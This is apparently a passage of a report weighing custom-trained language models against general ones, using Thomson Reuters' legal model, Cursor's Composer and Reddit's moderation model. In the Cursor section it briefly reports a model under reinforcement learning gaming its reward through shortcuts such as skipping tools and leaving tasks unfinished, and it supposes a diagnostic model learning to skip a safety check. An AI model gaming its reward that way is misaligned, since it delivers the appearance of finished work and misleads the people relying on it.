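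The general models in these experiments are now out of date. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are several generations old, and even GPT-5.4, which the Beijing team tested in 2026, is no longer OpenAI's best. Most of the direct comparisons also tested training and retrieval on the same small model, while a company can search its documents with a much stronger one. The results therefore probably make training look better than it would against a current frontier model with agentic search.

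## Thomson Reuters' legal model

In 2026 Thomson Reuters ran a test much closer to the choice a company faces. The Canadian company, which sells legal, tax and accounting information and owns the news agency Reuters, compared a large model it had trained on its own text with frontier models that had no such training. All the models had the same search tools. Thomson Reuters trained its model, called Thomson, partly on the contents of Westlaw, its legal research database, and launched it on 24 August. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, the scores and the computing used.

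### From commercial models to Qwen

Thomson Reuters tried easier methods first. It tested a customised version of OpenAI's o1-mini in CoCounsel, its AI assistant for lawyers, according to LegalTech Talk's *Thomson Reuters CoCounsel Tests Custom LLM from OpenAI*. It also fine-tuned models with LoRA. Lorica, who interviewed chief technology officer Joel Hron for The Data Exchange's *Why Build Your Own AI Model When Frontier Models Already Exist?* (2026), writes that LoRA made the models better at the targeted tasks and worse at others.

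In 2024 Thomson Reuters bought Safe Sign, a British start-up with a small legal language model. Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Is Coming, TR’s Own Legally-Trained LLM* (2026) reports that Thomson Reuters already planned to train an open model on its legal data. The team scored candidates on its internal tests and settled on Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It has 397 billion weights and uses 17 billion of them for each token. According to LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM* (2026), Hron said at a briefing that the team had changed its starting model nearly half a dozen times as better ones appeared.

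### How the team trained it

Qwen scored only 51.5 out of 100 on the company's test of political neutrality, a problem for the owner of a news agency. Researchers at Imperial College London therefore changed the model's values before its legal training. They found a pattern in its internal activity that was associated with the unwanted answers, removed it from the weights, and then trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The resulting model, Snowdon, scored 85.3 on neutrality and took only 210 processor-hours to make. But its score on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark fell from 70.6 to 56.3, so later training had to repair some damage as well as add knowledge.

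The team then worked with the data company DatologyAI to prepare text for continued pre-training, cutting a pool of 19 trillion tokens of public and in-house text down to 200 billion. About a third was Thomson Reuters' own documents, a third was new text that a model had written from those documents, and a third was general text to limit how much the model forgot from its earlier training.

That was not enough to prevent forgetting, so the team tried gentler training, including LoRA, smaller adjustments and shorter runs. Each of these protected the model's general abilities but taught it correspondingly less law. After post-training, none of the resulting models beat one that had skipped continued pre-training altogether. The team got better results by training hard and then averaging the new weights with the old ones:

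θ = αθ(new) + (1 − α)θ(old)

Intensive training, followed by averaging in a small share (α) of the newly trained model's weights, gave the best combination of legal and general scores and better results than skipping the stage. A firm that copied the 200-billion-token mixture without the averaging might spend the money and gain nothing.

In post-training, the team had a model write questions that a company document could answer, and used the document as the answer key. Thomson then learned from pairs of better and worse answers. The last stage, reinforcement learning, trained it in procedure more than in facts. Thomson researched legal questions with the company's own search tools, and other models graded its reports. One grader checked whether each cited source supported its claim. During the first round, the share of claims that a smaller version of Thomson supported rose from 47% to 65%,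 and the share with no citation fell from 13% to about 1%.

### The scores

Chen and colleagues tested Thomson, Snowdon, the original Qwen3.5 and seven other general models with the same prompts. All scores are out of 100, and the overall column also includes tests of political neutrality and robustness.

| Model | Overall | Legal | Tax | Journalism | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.5 | 78.3 | 86.3 | 82.3 | 78.7 |
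| Thomson | 78.5 | 78.4 | 85.1 | 80.9 | 76.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.0 | 75.6 | 80.2 | 83.0 | 79.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 77.2 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 79.0 | 75.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.5 | 76.5 | 83.8 | 66.3 | 76.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 75.7 | 76.1 | 86.7 | 84.5 | 76.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.7 | 75.3 | 85.4 | 74.1 | 73.3 |
| Snowdon | 73.6 | 72.7 | 79.3 | 76.2 | 75.3 |
| Qwen3.5 | 73.0 | 73.3 | 81.9 | 77.2 | 73.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71.9 | 75.1 | 81.8 | 78.6 | 73.8 |

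The next table breaks these averages down and gives the best score among the seven other general models.

| Test | Qwen3.5 | Thomson | Best other general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford LegalBench | 78.8 | 82.3 | 84.3 (Gemini) |
| Finding legal sources | 49.0 | 53.6 | 53.8 (Gemini, GPT-5.4) |
| Legal reasoning | 66.5 | 73.2 | 77.8 (Gemini) |
| Legal classification | 68.7 | 70.9 | 74.2 (Gemini) |
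| Answering from supplied legal documents | 74.1 | 79.7 | 79.0 (Kimi) |
| Legal summaries | 82.5 | 90.0 | 90.0 (GLM) |
| Understanding contracts | 68.4 | 71.0 | 77.2 (Kimi) |
| Lawyers' own questions | 86.7 | 89.2 | 88.6 (GPT-5.4) |
| Legal research reports | 87.3 | 88.9 | 90.8 (Opus) |
| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | 70.6 | 85.7 | 86.9 (Opus) |
| Tax research reports | 78.7 | 82.4 | 85.8 (Opus) |
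| Tax questions | 85.1 | 87.9 | 88.7 (Sonnet) |
| News research reports | 77.2 | 80.9 | 84.5 (Kimi) |
| General factual accuracy | 76.2 | 73.7 | 82.6 (Gemini) |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 75.3 | 75.9 (GLM) |
| Other languages | 77.6 | 78.4 | 85.7 (Gemini) |
| Following instructions | 85.6 | 91.4 | 89.4 (GLM) |
| Writing | 77.9 | 80.3 | 80.7 (DeepSeek) |
| General reasoning | 66.6 | 68.4 | 76.2 (Kimi) |
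| General agent tasks | 85.5 | 89.1 | 84.4 (Gemini) |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | 66.8 (Kimi) |
| Mathematics | 94.9 | 94.0 | 98.7 (Opus) |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 97.3 | 93.3 (Gemini) |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 60.3 | 78.2 (Opus) |

Thomson came second overall, 5.5 points above the model it started from. More than half of that gain came from two of the 24 tests, political neutrality and long documents, while the other 22 rose by an average of 2.9 points. Snowdon already scored 74.6 on long documents before continued pre-training, so the improvement there can't have come from the company's legal text. The ten legal tests rose by an average of about 5 points, with the largest gain on Harvey's benchmark.

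Chen and colleagues say their training was worth up to seven months of progress by the leading AI companies, which is impressive for a small team. But the most awkward comparison for Thomson Reuters is with GLM-5.2, which another developer had made free to download by June, two months before Thomson came out. It scored 78.1 on the legal tests to Thomson's 78.4.

Thomson got worse at coding, and its robustness score fell too. That score combines two legal tests. In one, the question leaves out a necessary fact, and Thomson became better at noticing this. In the other, a user tells the model to write an argument that relies on an overruled precedent. If the combined score is a plain average, Qwen scored about 81 on overruled precedents, Thomson about 63 and Opus 4.8 about 99. Snowdon scored about 33, so the damage probably came from changing the model's values, and later training repaired only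 part of it.

In July, Hron and Schwarz (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Built Its Own AI Model*, had said Thomson was ahead of GPT-5.5. It won five of their seven comparisons:

| Test | Thomson | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford LegalBench | 82.3 | 83.2 |
| PRBench, hard legal questions | 35.2 | 33.3 |
| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | 85.7 | 78.1 |
| Following instructions | 91.4 | 88.5 |
| General reasoning | 68.4 | 58.9 |
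| Coding | 39.9 | 41.4 |
| Long documents | 75.3 | 70.3 |

According to a note under the scores, GPT-5.5 ran with its reasoning mode off, while Thomson used extra computing when answering. With a single attempt at each question, Thomson scored 31.6 on PRBench, below GPT-5.5. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models.

### Training or access to Westlaw?

In *How we built Thomson*, Kardos-Nyheim (2026) puts most weight on whether citations hold up when checked. Thomson scored 0.83, and two leading frontier models scored 0.65 and 0.68. But Thomson searched Westlaw and Practical Law, the company's collection of legal guidance, while the other two could search only the open web. The comparison may help a lawyer choose between products, but it can't show what the training contributed.

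Chen and colleagues also gave every model, including the original Qwen, the same research tools. The models answered 53 questions on law, 48 on tax and 100 on journalism. The citation score measures how many claims the cited sources support, and the completeness score measures how much of an expert's checklist the report covers.

| | Thomson | Qwen3.5 | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
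|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law: citations | 83 | 85 | 86 | 75 | 76 | 82 |
| Law: completeness | 87 | 82 | 89 | 86 | 85 | 69 |
| Tax: citations | 80 | 83 | 88 | 83 | 88 | 88 |
| Tax: completeness | 75 | 63 | 77 | 71 | 66 | 53 |
| Journalism: citations | 82 | 83 | 80 | 66 | 93 | 86 |
| Journalism: completeness | 69 | 61 | 74 | 65 | 37 | 71 |

With the same tools, the untrained Qwen scored slightly higher than Thomson on citations in all three fields. The advantage that Kardos-Nyheim reports therefore came from access to Westlaw, not from training on it. Training made the reports more complete, by 5 points in law, 8 in journalism and 12 in tax. Thomson Reuters (2026) said in its launch statement that training produces gains that access to content alone does not, and the completeness scores support this. But Opus 4.8, which had seen none of the company's archive in training except whatever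 was in its general training data, beat Thomson on both measures in law and tax. Some of these gaps could be due to chance, especially since each field had only about 50 questions.

Training produced better results in the smaller Thomson, which is based on a Qwen model with 35 billion weights. Its citation score on tax questions rose from 68 to 89, and its completeness score in law rose from 71 to 81. Training may be worth more to a firm that needs a small model than to one that can run a large one.

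As with the citation scores, Thomson did better than its rivals when lawyers judged the answers. Thirty-five attorney-editors compared answers to 3,035 requests they had written. They preferred Thomson in 53% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the rival, and the rival in 29% to 33%. The five rivals were GPT-5.5, two versions of GPT-5.6, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. Thomson again had access to the legal databases, while its rivals had access to the web. The raters found Thomson's legal answers more complete and useful than its rivals', but about equally sound in law. When they compared Thomson with and without its legal tools, they preferred the version with the tools for 57% of legal requests and the version without them for 24%. The raters were probably Thomson Reuters staff, since about 1,500 of its employees have the title attorney-editor, but they didn't know which system had written which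 answer.

### Why $450,000 and $40 million are both correct

The final training run cost less than $450,000. It used 87,842 processor-hours on Nvidia B200s over three weeks, at about $5 per processor-hour. Reinforcement learning, which taught the model how to do its work, took 57% of those hours, more than continued pre-training. The run used almost twice as much computation as BloombergGPT's training, at about a sixth of the estimated cost. The amount of computation was less than a twentieth of the threshold for the EU's strictest rules on general models.

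The $40 million covers about two years of work, including staff, experts, outside partners and all the other computing. Lorica puts the core team at roughly 30 scientists and engineers. At an assumed $400,000 a year each, they alone would cost $24 million over two years. The team also paid for experiments with earlier starting models, the training system, and more than 11,000 test items that experts wrote or checked. Partner-level lawyers worked full-time for months on marking schemes for the hardest research questions.

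The $450,000 covers only running a training recipe that the company had already spent roughly $40 million developing. The report on Thomson says most of the $40 million went on reusable research, engineering and experiments, so the next model should cost far less than that. It will still cost more than $450,000, because someone has to choose a new starting model, prepare the data and check the result. The company took three months to get from its first experiments with Qwen3.5 to the finished models.

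Neither figure includes the resources Thomson Reuters had already paid for. Lorica lists more than 3,000 legal and tax experts, decades of carefully labelled documents, several trillion tokens of content and mature search products. A firm without these would have to buy or build them before it could use the same method.

### What Thomson does in CoCounsel

Hron told Lorica that Thomson handles about 5% to 10% of inference in CoCounsel. CoCounsel uses it mainly to review large sets of documents, such as the contracts of a company that another firm wants to buy. It is the default model for Tabular Analysis, the feature that does this, but a customer's administrator can choose another. Claude, OpenAI and Gemini models and some smaller ones still do the rest of CoCounsel's work.

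Bulk review suits a custom model because the task repeats thousands of times, the company can measure accuracy, and a small saving on each document adds up. Thomson Reuters has its own near-frontier model but still sends at least nine-tenths of this product's work to other models. Hron expects Thomson's share to grow, and the company has begun talking to large law firms about using the model directly or training it further on their own files.

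### When would it pay for itself?

A custom model that replaces a more expensive one saves money on every token. The number of tokens, in millions, that it must process to recover its fixed cost is

N = F / (P − C)

where F is the fixed cost, P is the price of a million tokens from the alternative model, and C is the cost of running the custom model for a million tokens.

The following calculation uses assumed prices for illustration. Suppose a frontier model costs $5 per million tokens, averaged over input and output, and Thomson costs $1 per million to run, saving $4 per million. For Thomson to cost $1 per million, a server with eight processors at $5 an hour each, or $40 an hour in total, would have to handle 40 million tokens an hour. The table also includes a more realistic repeat, which adds three months' pay for 30 people at the salary assumed above and comes to $3.45 million.

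| Alternative to Thomson | Saving per million tokens | To recover $40 million | To recover $3.45 million | To recover $450,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model at $5 | $4 | 10 trillion tokens | 863 billion | 113 billion |
| Cheaper general model at $2 | $1 | 40 trillion | 3.5 trillion | 450 billion |
| Untrained Qwen, four passes per answer, at $4 | $3 | 13.3 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 150 billion |
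| Untrained open-weight model of the same size at $1 | nothing | never | never | never |

Chen and colleagues report that the system on which Thomson Reuters runs its own and other open models processed nearly 700 billion tokens between April and August 2026, or about 1.9 trillion a year at that rate. If Thomson had processed all of those tokens in place of a $5 model, the company would recover $40 million in a little over five years, $3.45 million in five or six months and $450,000 in about three weeks. The real periods would be longer, because much of that traffic went to other models.

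Five years is too long to recover the cost of a model that a freely downloadable one nearly matched at launch. Recovering $40 million in two years would take 5 trillion tokens a year. If that were 7.5% of CoCounsel's work, the whole product would have to process 67 trillion tokens a year. Xira reports that CoCounsel has a million users, so each would need to process about 670 pages every working day. A lawyer reviewing contracts for a merger might do that, but the average user probably doesn't. On cost alone, the first model is hard to justify, but repeat training runs could pay for themselves quickly.

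The result depends heavily on how busy the processors are. If they are idle three-quarters of the time, running Thomson costs $4 per million tokens instead of $1, and every break-even point against the $5 model is four times as far away. This could easily happen at a law firm whose lawyers all work the same office hours.

The third row of the table comes from an experiment in which the original Qwen wrote three answers and then combined them into a fourth, which raised its average on four groups of tests to 71.2. Thomson scored 71.9 with one answer, at about a quarter of the cost. This result is the best financial argument for the training, because the company pays for the improvement once instead of on every question.

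Most firms should look first at the last row. Thomson Reuters saved 19.7% by running GLM-5.2 on its own system instead of paying another company to host it, and that saving didn't require training the model. If an open-weight model does the job well enough without further training, training it adds a cost and saves nothing. Training is then worth the money only if it produces better answers or brings benefits this calculation leaves out, such as income from selling the model to law firms.

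### How typical is Thomson Reuters?

Chen and colleagues argue that a wide range of institutions could do the same. Their method could work in other fields, since little in it is specific to law. But Kardos-Nyheim says the scarce inputs are the collection of documents and the people who know what a correct answer looks like, not the computing. That is a good reason to doubt that many firms could follow Thomson Reuters, which has both because it is in the unusual business of selling carefully edited text.

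The bottling firm's 50 million tokens are less than a thousandth of the company documents in Thomson's training mixture. Those documents came from under 10% of what Thomson Reuters owns. Editors had already checked and labelled much of that material because lawyers pay to search it. Nobody has done this for the bottling firm's service reports, and writing marking schemes would take its senior engineers away from customers' machines.

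Thomson Reuters can also find the money more easily. trend.at's *Thomson Reuters steigert Umsatz und hebt Jahresziele an* (2026) puts its third-quarter revenue at $1.83 billion, so $40 million is about two days' revenue. Xira reports that the company invests more than $200 million a year in AI products. It can spread the cost of a model over a million users and later over its tax products, while a firm that builds a model for its own staff gains only the time the model saves them.

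Even with these advantages, the improvement was modest, and *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance* concludes that Thomson Reuters will therefore have to prove to customers that its products are worth the price. However, general models had already learned much of the law. A firm whose work depends on a system absent from public text has less data than Thomson Reuters, but each token may improve its model more.

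## C3 AI, Cursor and Reddit: models trained for one company's code, tools and rules

General models have had far less chance to learn one company's software or rules than to learn the law. C3 AI has its own system for building applications, Cursor has its own tools for writing code, and Reddit has more than 100,000 communities, each with its own norms. All three trained models mainly to act correctly within these systems, which takes more than knowing facts about them.

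### C3 AI's Type System

C3 AI's developers use the Type System to define the data and operations in an application. General models were not trained on it, just as they were not trained on Ericsson's in-house language. Lorica reports that models with retrieval alone passed 11% of C3 AI's internal coding test. Frontier models acting as agents with tools passed about 60%, but took roughly two minutes to respond.

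That is a large improvement for a method that changes no weights. It suggests that a general model can learn a good deal about an unfamiliar system while working on a task, presumably by opening definitions, running code and reading the errors. But it keeps none of this when the task ends, whereas a trained model has done most of the learning in advance. A programmer who asked the agent forty questions a day would spend 80 minutes waiting for answers, and about 16 of them would still be wrong.

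C3 AI uses its own model, Narwhal, for coding on its platform, documentation, customer support and tools for agents. The wider platform still works with other companies' models. C3 AI says a small data-science group trained Narwhal. The group already had the company's code, documentation, tests and feedback from live use. It has repeated the training on five generations of open-weight models as better ones appeared.

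Lorica gives no pass rate or response time for Narwhal and doesn't describe the tasks in the test. The two published scores are good evidence that general models had trouble with the Type System, but they don't show how much Narwhal helped. C3 AI would have an excellent case for training if Narwhal passed 65% of the tasks in ten seconds, but a 45% pass rate would mean the company had given up accuracy for speed.

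General agents are also getting faster. Cursor reports that on version 4.0 of its own coding test, CursorBench, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 scored 30.8% at its "high" setting and averaged 85 steps per task. Its successor, Sonnet 5.5, scored 47.8% and averaged 41 steps, at about a third of the cost. If C3 AI's agents improved as much, the two-minute wait would fall to about one minute without any training by C3 AI. A minute is still a long wait for someone in the middle of writing a program, so Narwhal could remain useful, but for a shrinking share of the work.

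### How Cursor trained Composer

Cursor is a program in which AI agents write and edit code. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November, according to *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (Ehsan, 2026). Customers can use Cursor's own model, Composer, or models from several other developers. *Composer 2 Technical Report*, by Cursor's research team (2026), explains how the team trained the second version of Composer.

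General models can already program, but Cursor wanted a model that was also well practised with its own tools, which search a codebase, edit files, run commands and look things up on the web. Cursor did not train the resulting model, Composer, on each customer's private code, so even after heavy training it has to search for and read that code when it gets a task.

Cursor's team compared three open-weight models on three tests before choosing Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. The first used questions about software libraries whose answers an earlier version of Composer had needed to look up. In the second, the models had to work out the state of a file after a long series of edits. The third measured how well each model predicted Cursor's private code, which none of them should have seen.

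| Test | Kimi K2.5 | GLM-5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library questions (higher is better) | 83.2% | 79.2% | 68.9% |
| Errors in reconstructing files (lower is better) | 86 | 92 | 66 |
| Error in predicting private code, in millions (lower is better) | 13.81 | 14.11 | 11.75 |

DeepSeek did best on two of the three, but the team preferred Kimi because it was strong overall and ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. The team ignored tests of how well the models worked as agents, since reinforcement learning would change that ability greatly. A company choosing a base model from a public ranking of agents could easily pick the wrong one.

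The team then continued the model's pre-training on a large dataset made up mostly of code. It spent most of the computing on passages of 32,000 tokens, moved to 256,000 so that the model could handle long sessions, and finished with a short round of fine-tuning. To test whether this stage helped, the team gave a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of the same training, each followed by identical reinforcement learning. The better a model had become at predicting code, the higher it scored after reinforcement learning. Continued pre-training doesn't help every project equally, though, and Thomson Reuters had struggled to get any lasting benefit from it.

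For reinforcement learning, the team gave each practice task its own virtual machine, with a codebase and a request. The model attempted the task several times, reading files, making changes and running programs as it would for a customer. A grader scored each result for correctness, brevity and good programming practice. A copy of Cursor's live system ran alongside so search and other tools behaved as they do in the product. Each computer cluster could manage hundreds of thousands of these virtual machines and start more than 500 a second.

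The reward also included a penalty for effort:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Effort, x, combines the number of tokens, tool calls and turns, while k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for example, the penalty is 2 points for an effort of 3, 4 points for an effort of 8, and 6 points for an effort of 15. Each extra step adds less to the penalty than the one before, which pushes the model to finish easy jobs quickly without making it give up on hard ones.

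At one stage the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, or using only the command line and ignoring its other tools. The researchers added rewards to correct this, and penalties for making a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. The bottling firm would face the same problem if it trained a model on a simulator of its machines, because a model rewarded for quick diagnoses might learn to skip the pressure check.

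Reinforcement learning improved both Composer's average attempt and its best of several attempts on tasks kept out of training. Composer had become more consistent, and it had also begun to solve tasks that it would previously have failed on every one of those attempts. According to Thinking Machines, reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already gets right some of the time, so Composer may have solved some of these tasks very rarely before. Even so, a programmer who asks only once or twice is now more likely to get a working solution.

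### Composer against general models

Cursor's engineers built the CursorBench test from their own working sessions. One task starts with a brief complaint that a program reports failure even after a retry has succeeded. The model has to compare the code with the logs, ignore unrelated warnings and trace the fault to a tool that converts the code before it runs. The median solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public tests.

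The next table gives percentages from the Composer 2 report. Figures in brackets are the scores the other developers published for their own models.

| Model | CursorBench 3 | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 (77.8) | 58.0 (65.4) |

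Training raised Kimi's score by 25 points on CursorBench but by less than 9 on SWE-bench Multilingual. The score Moonshot itself reported for Kimi on that public test is almost the same as Composer 2's. The training therefore helped most with Cursor's kind of task in Cursor's software, as the company wanted. The results are weaker evidence that Composer had become much better at programming in general.

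Cursor chose the tasks and ran the tests. Epoch AI, a research group, also publishes CursorBench results, but it takes them from Cursor's leaderboard, so they aren't an independent check. The private tasks also didn't stay entirely private. Cursor admits that the training data for Grok 4.5 accidentally included an old copy of Cursor's codebase, which gave the model an unknown advantage. Moon (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* that Grok 4.5 was the first model SpaceX's AI division trained with Cursor.

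An outside test supports Cursor's main claim, which is about price. Composer 2 cost $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens at launch, according to The Decoder's *Cursor takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Composer 2*. Its successor, Composer 2.5, has the same standard price. Artificial Analysis' *Cursor's Composer 2.5* (2026) gave Composer 2.5 62 points on an index of coding agents in May, up from 48 for Composer 2. Only Opus 4.7 (66) and GPT-5.5 (65) scored higher, and only at their most expensive settings. At those settings, they cost $4.10 and $4.82 per task, respectively, compared with $0.07 for standard Composer 2.5 and $0.44 for its fast version. Most of Composer's improvement came from one of the index's three tests, where its score rose from 12% to 47%.

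The result was impressive, but general models soon caught up on price as well. The table below compares Composer 2.5 with the cheapest general model that scored at least as high on each version of CursorBench. The versions contain different tasks, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| CursorBench version | Composer 2.5 | Cheapest general model at least as good | Top model |
|---|---|---|---|
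| 3.2 | 56.1%, $0.44 a task | GPT-5.6 Luna, 56.8%, $0.82 | Claude Fable 5, 70.5%, $17.32 |
| 4.0 | 27.7%, $0.68 a task | Claude Haiku 5.5, 30.9%, $0.08 | Claude Opus 5.5, 57.8%, $13.43 |

On version 3.2, the cheapest general model that matched Composer 2.5 cost nearly twice as much. On the harder version 4.0, Anthropic's small general model Haiku 5.5, at its lowest setting, beat Composer for less than an eighth of the cost. At a higher setting, Haiku scored 42.3% and still cost less than half as much as Composer. Cursor's newest list, version 4.1, no longer includes Composer and ranks Google's Gemini 4 Neon first, with 65.4% at $10.67 per task.

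Composer 2.5's lead on price lasted less than seven months. A software company with very many users might still earn back its training costs in that time, but a manufacturer that had just finished connecting a custom model to its systems would have had little time to benefit.

### Reddit's moderation model and Amazon Nova Forge

Reddit trained its model with Nova Forge, a service that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, launched in December 2025. AWS told CNBC that the service would cost $100,000 a year, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS introduces Nova Forge for training bespoke ‘Novella’ frontier models* (2025). The fee is far less than the $40 million that Thomson Reuters spent, but a customer also needs people to prepare data, write tests and judge the results.

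Nova Forge gives customers checkpoints, which are copies of Amazon's Nova models saved at different points in their training. The three checkpoints come from the end of pre-training, from mid-training, and from the end of post-training. AWS recommends the pre-training checkpoint for companies with very large amounts of unlabelled text and the mid-training checkpoint for those with less. A company that has only example answers can start from the post-trained model.

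Developers normally lower the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, as training nears its end. A company that adds a lot of new material after that must either accept that the model will learn little of it or raise the rate again and risk more forgetting. The early checkpoint lets a company add its data while the model is still learning quickly. The company can also mix in some of the data that Amazon used for Nova, to protect the model's general abilities. Companies that start from an open-weight model usually have to find their own general data, because few developers release the text they trained on.

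Customers can also use their own systems for reinforcement learning. Nova produces an attempt, the customer's software tests it and returns a score, and AWS uses the score in training. A chemistry laboratory, for example, could use its own simulator without copying it to Amazon. According to AWS, the customer can then import the model into Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models, and use it privately.

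In Kazuya's transcript *AWS re:Invent 2025*, Reddit engineer Rosa Català explains why the company wanted a custom-trained model. Reddit already had separate add-ons for spam, harassment, violent content and other problems. Adapting to a new threat meant collecting data, retraining and redeploying, which could take days or weeks. Reddit would have needed more than 100,000 models to reflect the norms of every community. Català said even the best general models had not seen Reddit's data on how users, moderators and communities react to one another.

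Reddit first built tests from past moderation decisions. It then fine-tuned Nova on simple judgements, followed by harder ones, and later tried training from the pre-training checkpoint on a mix of its own data and Amazon's. According to the transcript's summary, precision, the share of flagged posts that break the rules, rose by 26 percentage points, and missed threats fell by 25%. For example, if precision had been 60% before, 400 of every 1,000 flags would have been mistakes, and the new model would cut that to 140. If the old system had missed 20 of every 100 threats, the new one would miss 15.

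Both kinds of error fell, so Reddit didn't simply make the filter stricter or more lenient. Chris Slowe, Reddit's chief technology officer, says on AWS's product page that Reddit is replacing several separate models with a single, more accurate system. But the summary doesn't include the starting figures or a comparison with a frontier model that had the community's rules in its prompt. A general model might also let Reddit use one system instead of many.

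Training is more useful for teaching a model how moderators apply vague rules than for teaching it the rules themselves. A community's written rules are short enough to put in a prompt, and moderators can change them at any time without retraining anything. How moderators apply a vague rule is harder to write down, because the evidence is spread across a vast number of past decisions. Català also complained that older models learned from history and missed new slang. A custom model learns from history too, so Reddit is relying on it to generalise better.

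The chipmaker GlobalFoundries used Nova Forge for a problem much like C3 AI's. Haritez Narisetty, a director there, says on the same AWS page that general models weren't good enough with the company's private codebase. Its custom version of Nova 2 Lite beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 20 percentage points at producing equivalent function calls and by 16 at writing new code. This is useful evidence, but Narisetty doesn't say whether Sonnet could search the codebase or run its code, and C3 AI's jump from 11% to 60% came from that kind of help. Anthropic has also released at least two newer Sonnet models, and Sonnet 5.5 might give a different result.

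### When a smaller model is worth training

High volume and quick responses can justify a custom model even if it is no more accurate than a general one. At the prices Artificial Analysis measured in May, a million coding tasks would have cost $70,000 with standard Composer 2.5 and $4.1 million with Opus 4.7, which scored only four points higher. Cursor has a business of that size, bringing SpaceX $608 million in revenue between 14 August and the end of September, according to Ehsan. A firm with a thousand tasks a month would have saved about $48,000 a year by using Composer instead of Opus, less than half of Nova Forge's fee.

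A smaller model isn't always faster at finishing a job, so speed needs measuring too. Composer 2.5's fast version averaged 6.7 minutes per task in the Artificial Analysis test, compared with 5.8 for Opus 4.7 at medium effort. Speed matters most when a person is waiting, as at C3 AI, or when a harmful post stays visible until the model checks it. A small moderation model can respond quickly because its answer is very short and it doesn't need the long series of steps that a coding agent does.

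But the custom model has to beat the cheapest general model that does the job well enough, and such models keep getting cheaper. At the same setting, GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.82 per task on CursorBench 3.2 and $0.25 on version 4.0. It used more tokens on version 4.0's harder tasks, but its price had fallen. A vendor can suddenly make a custom model uneconomic by cutting the price of an existing model.

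When a better base model comes out, a company can train again on it, as C3 AI has done. Cursor instead used Kimi K2.5 for both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5. On CursorBench 3.2, the newer Kimi K3 scored up to 60.8% without Cursor's training, compared with 56.1% for Composer 2.5. Cursor's training no longer made up for the older base in accuracy, but it still had some value because Kimi K3 cost about six times as much per task.

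Cursor has automated some of the work of retraining. Its *Composer* page describes using earlier versions of the model to set up new practice environments. Cursor has also used customers' interactions as rewards and released improved versions several times a day. This partly closes the "learning gap" that NANDA's interviewees complained about, because the model's weights no longer stay fixed for months. Such frequent retraining requires enough users to supply a steady stream of feedback, which the bottling firm's service department would not have.

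Cursor's project is far larger than what most companies mean by customising a model. The company says 85% of the computing behind Composer 2.5 went into its own additional training, and the rest went into the Kimi model it started from. Cursor is now working with SpaceX's AI division on a much larger model, trained from scratch with ten times as much computing. Cursor (2026) described Grok 4.6, released in August, as an early look at what the two could build together. Cursor is becoming a developer of frontier models, so it is a poor guide to what a manufacturer could do with Forge or Nova Forge.

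Training its own model also gives Cursor something to offer customers if it loses access to other companies' models, a benefit that test scores don't measure. OpenAI reportedly planned to cut off Cursor's access to its models on 12 November, then temporarily extended the access without giving an end date. Ehsan notes that SpaceX has not confirmed this. If the access ends, Cursor will still have Composer, although cheaper general models now beat it.

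## Control over the model and the June 2026 loss of access to Anthropic's models

OpenAI's reported plan to cut off Cursor is an example of a wider risk. A company that rents a model depends on a supplier that can withdraw it, change it or raise its price, and on the government that regulates the supplier. This dependence is a reason to want control over a model even if retrieval answers every question about the business correctly. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in January 2026 that a firm gets this control only by putting its knowledge into the weights of its own model. In June, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for every customer.

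### Nadella's argument

At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January, Nadella called the location of a data centre "the least important thing" about sovereignty (Digital Watch, *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft*, 2026). He said sovereignty depends on whether a firm can put its tacit knowledge, the know-how its people build up by working together, into the weights of a model it controls. In his view, a firm that can't do this has "by definition" no sovereignty and is leaking value to a model company.

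By saying "by definition", Nadella assumed what he needed to show. The bottling firm could keep its service records, test questions and instructions on its own servers and rent a model to read them. If the supplier withdrew the model, the firm would still have everything it knows and would need only another model. Model weights also cannot hold know-how that nobody has recorded.

In the same conversation, Nadella also said a firm's intellectual property lies in how it combines several models, closed and open, and supplies them with its own data. He described building a model as one option among several.

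By June Nadella had largely moved to this second position. In an essay posted on X on 14 June, two days after the order against Anthropic, he urged every company to build a "learning loop". Javaid Sofi, writing for ProMarket, describes this as the system around a model, including the company's data, its tests and its record of which answers worked, all kept outside any one model. The Stack reports that Nadella called the ability to switch out the main general model a test of sovereignty. A firm that only rents models could pass that test, but one whose knowledge sits in a single set of custom weights could fail unless it had kept the training data and could train a replacement.

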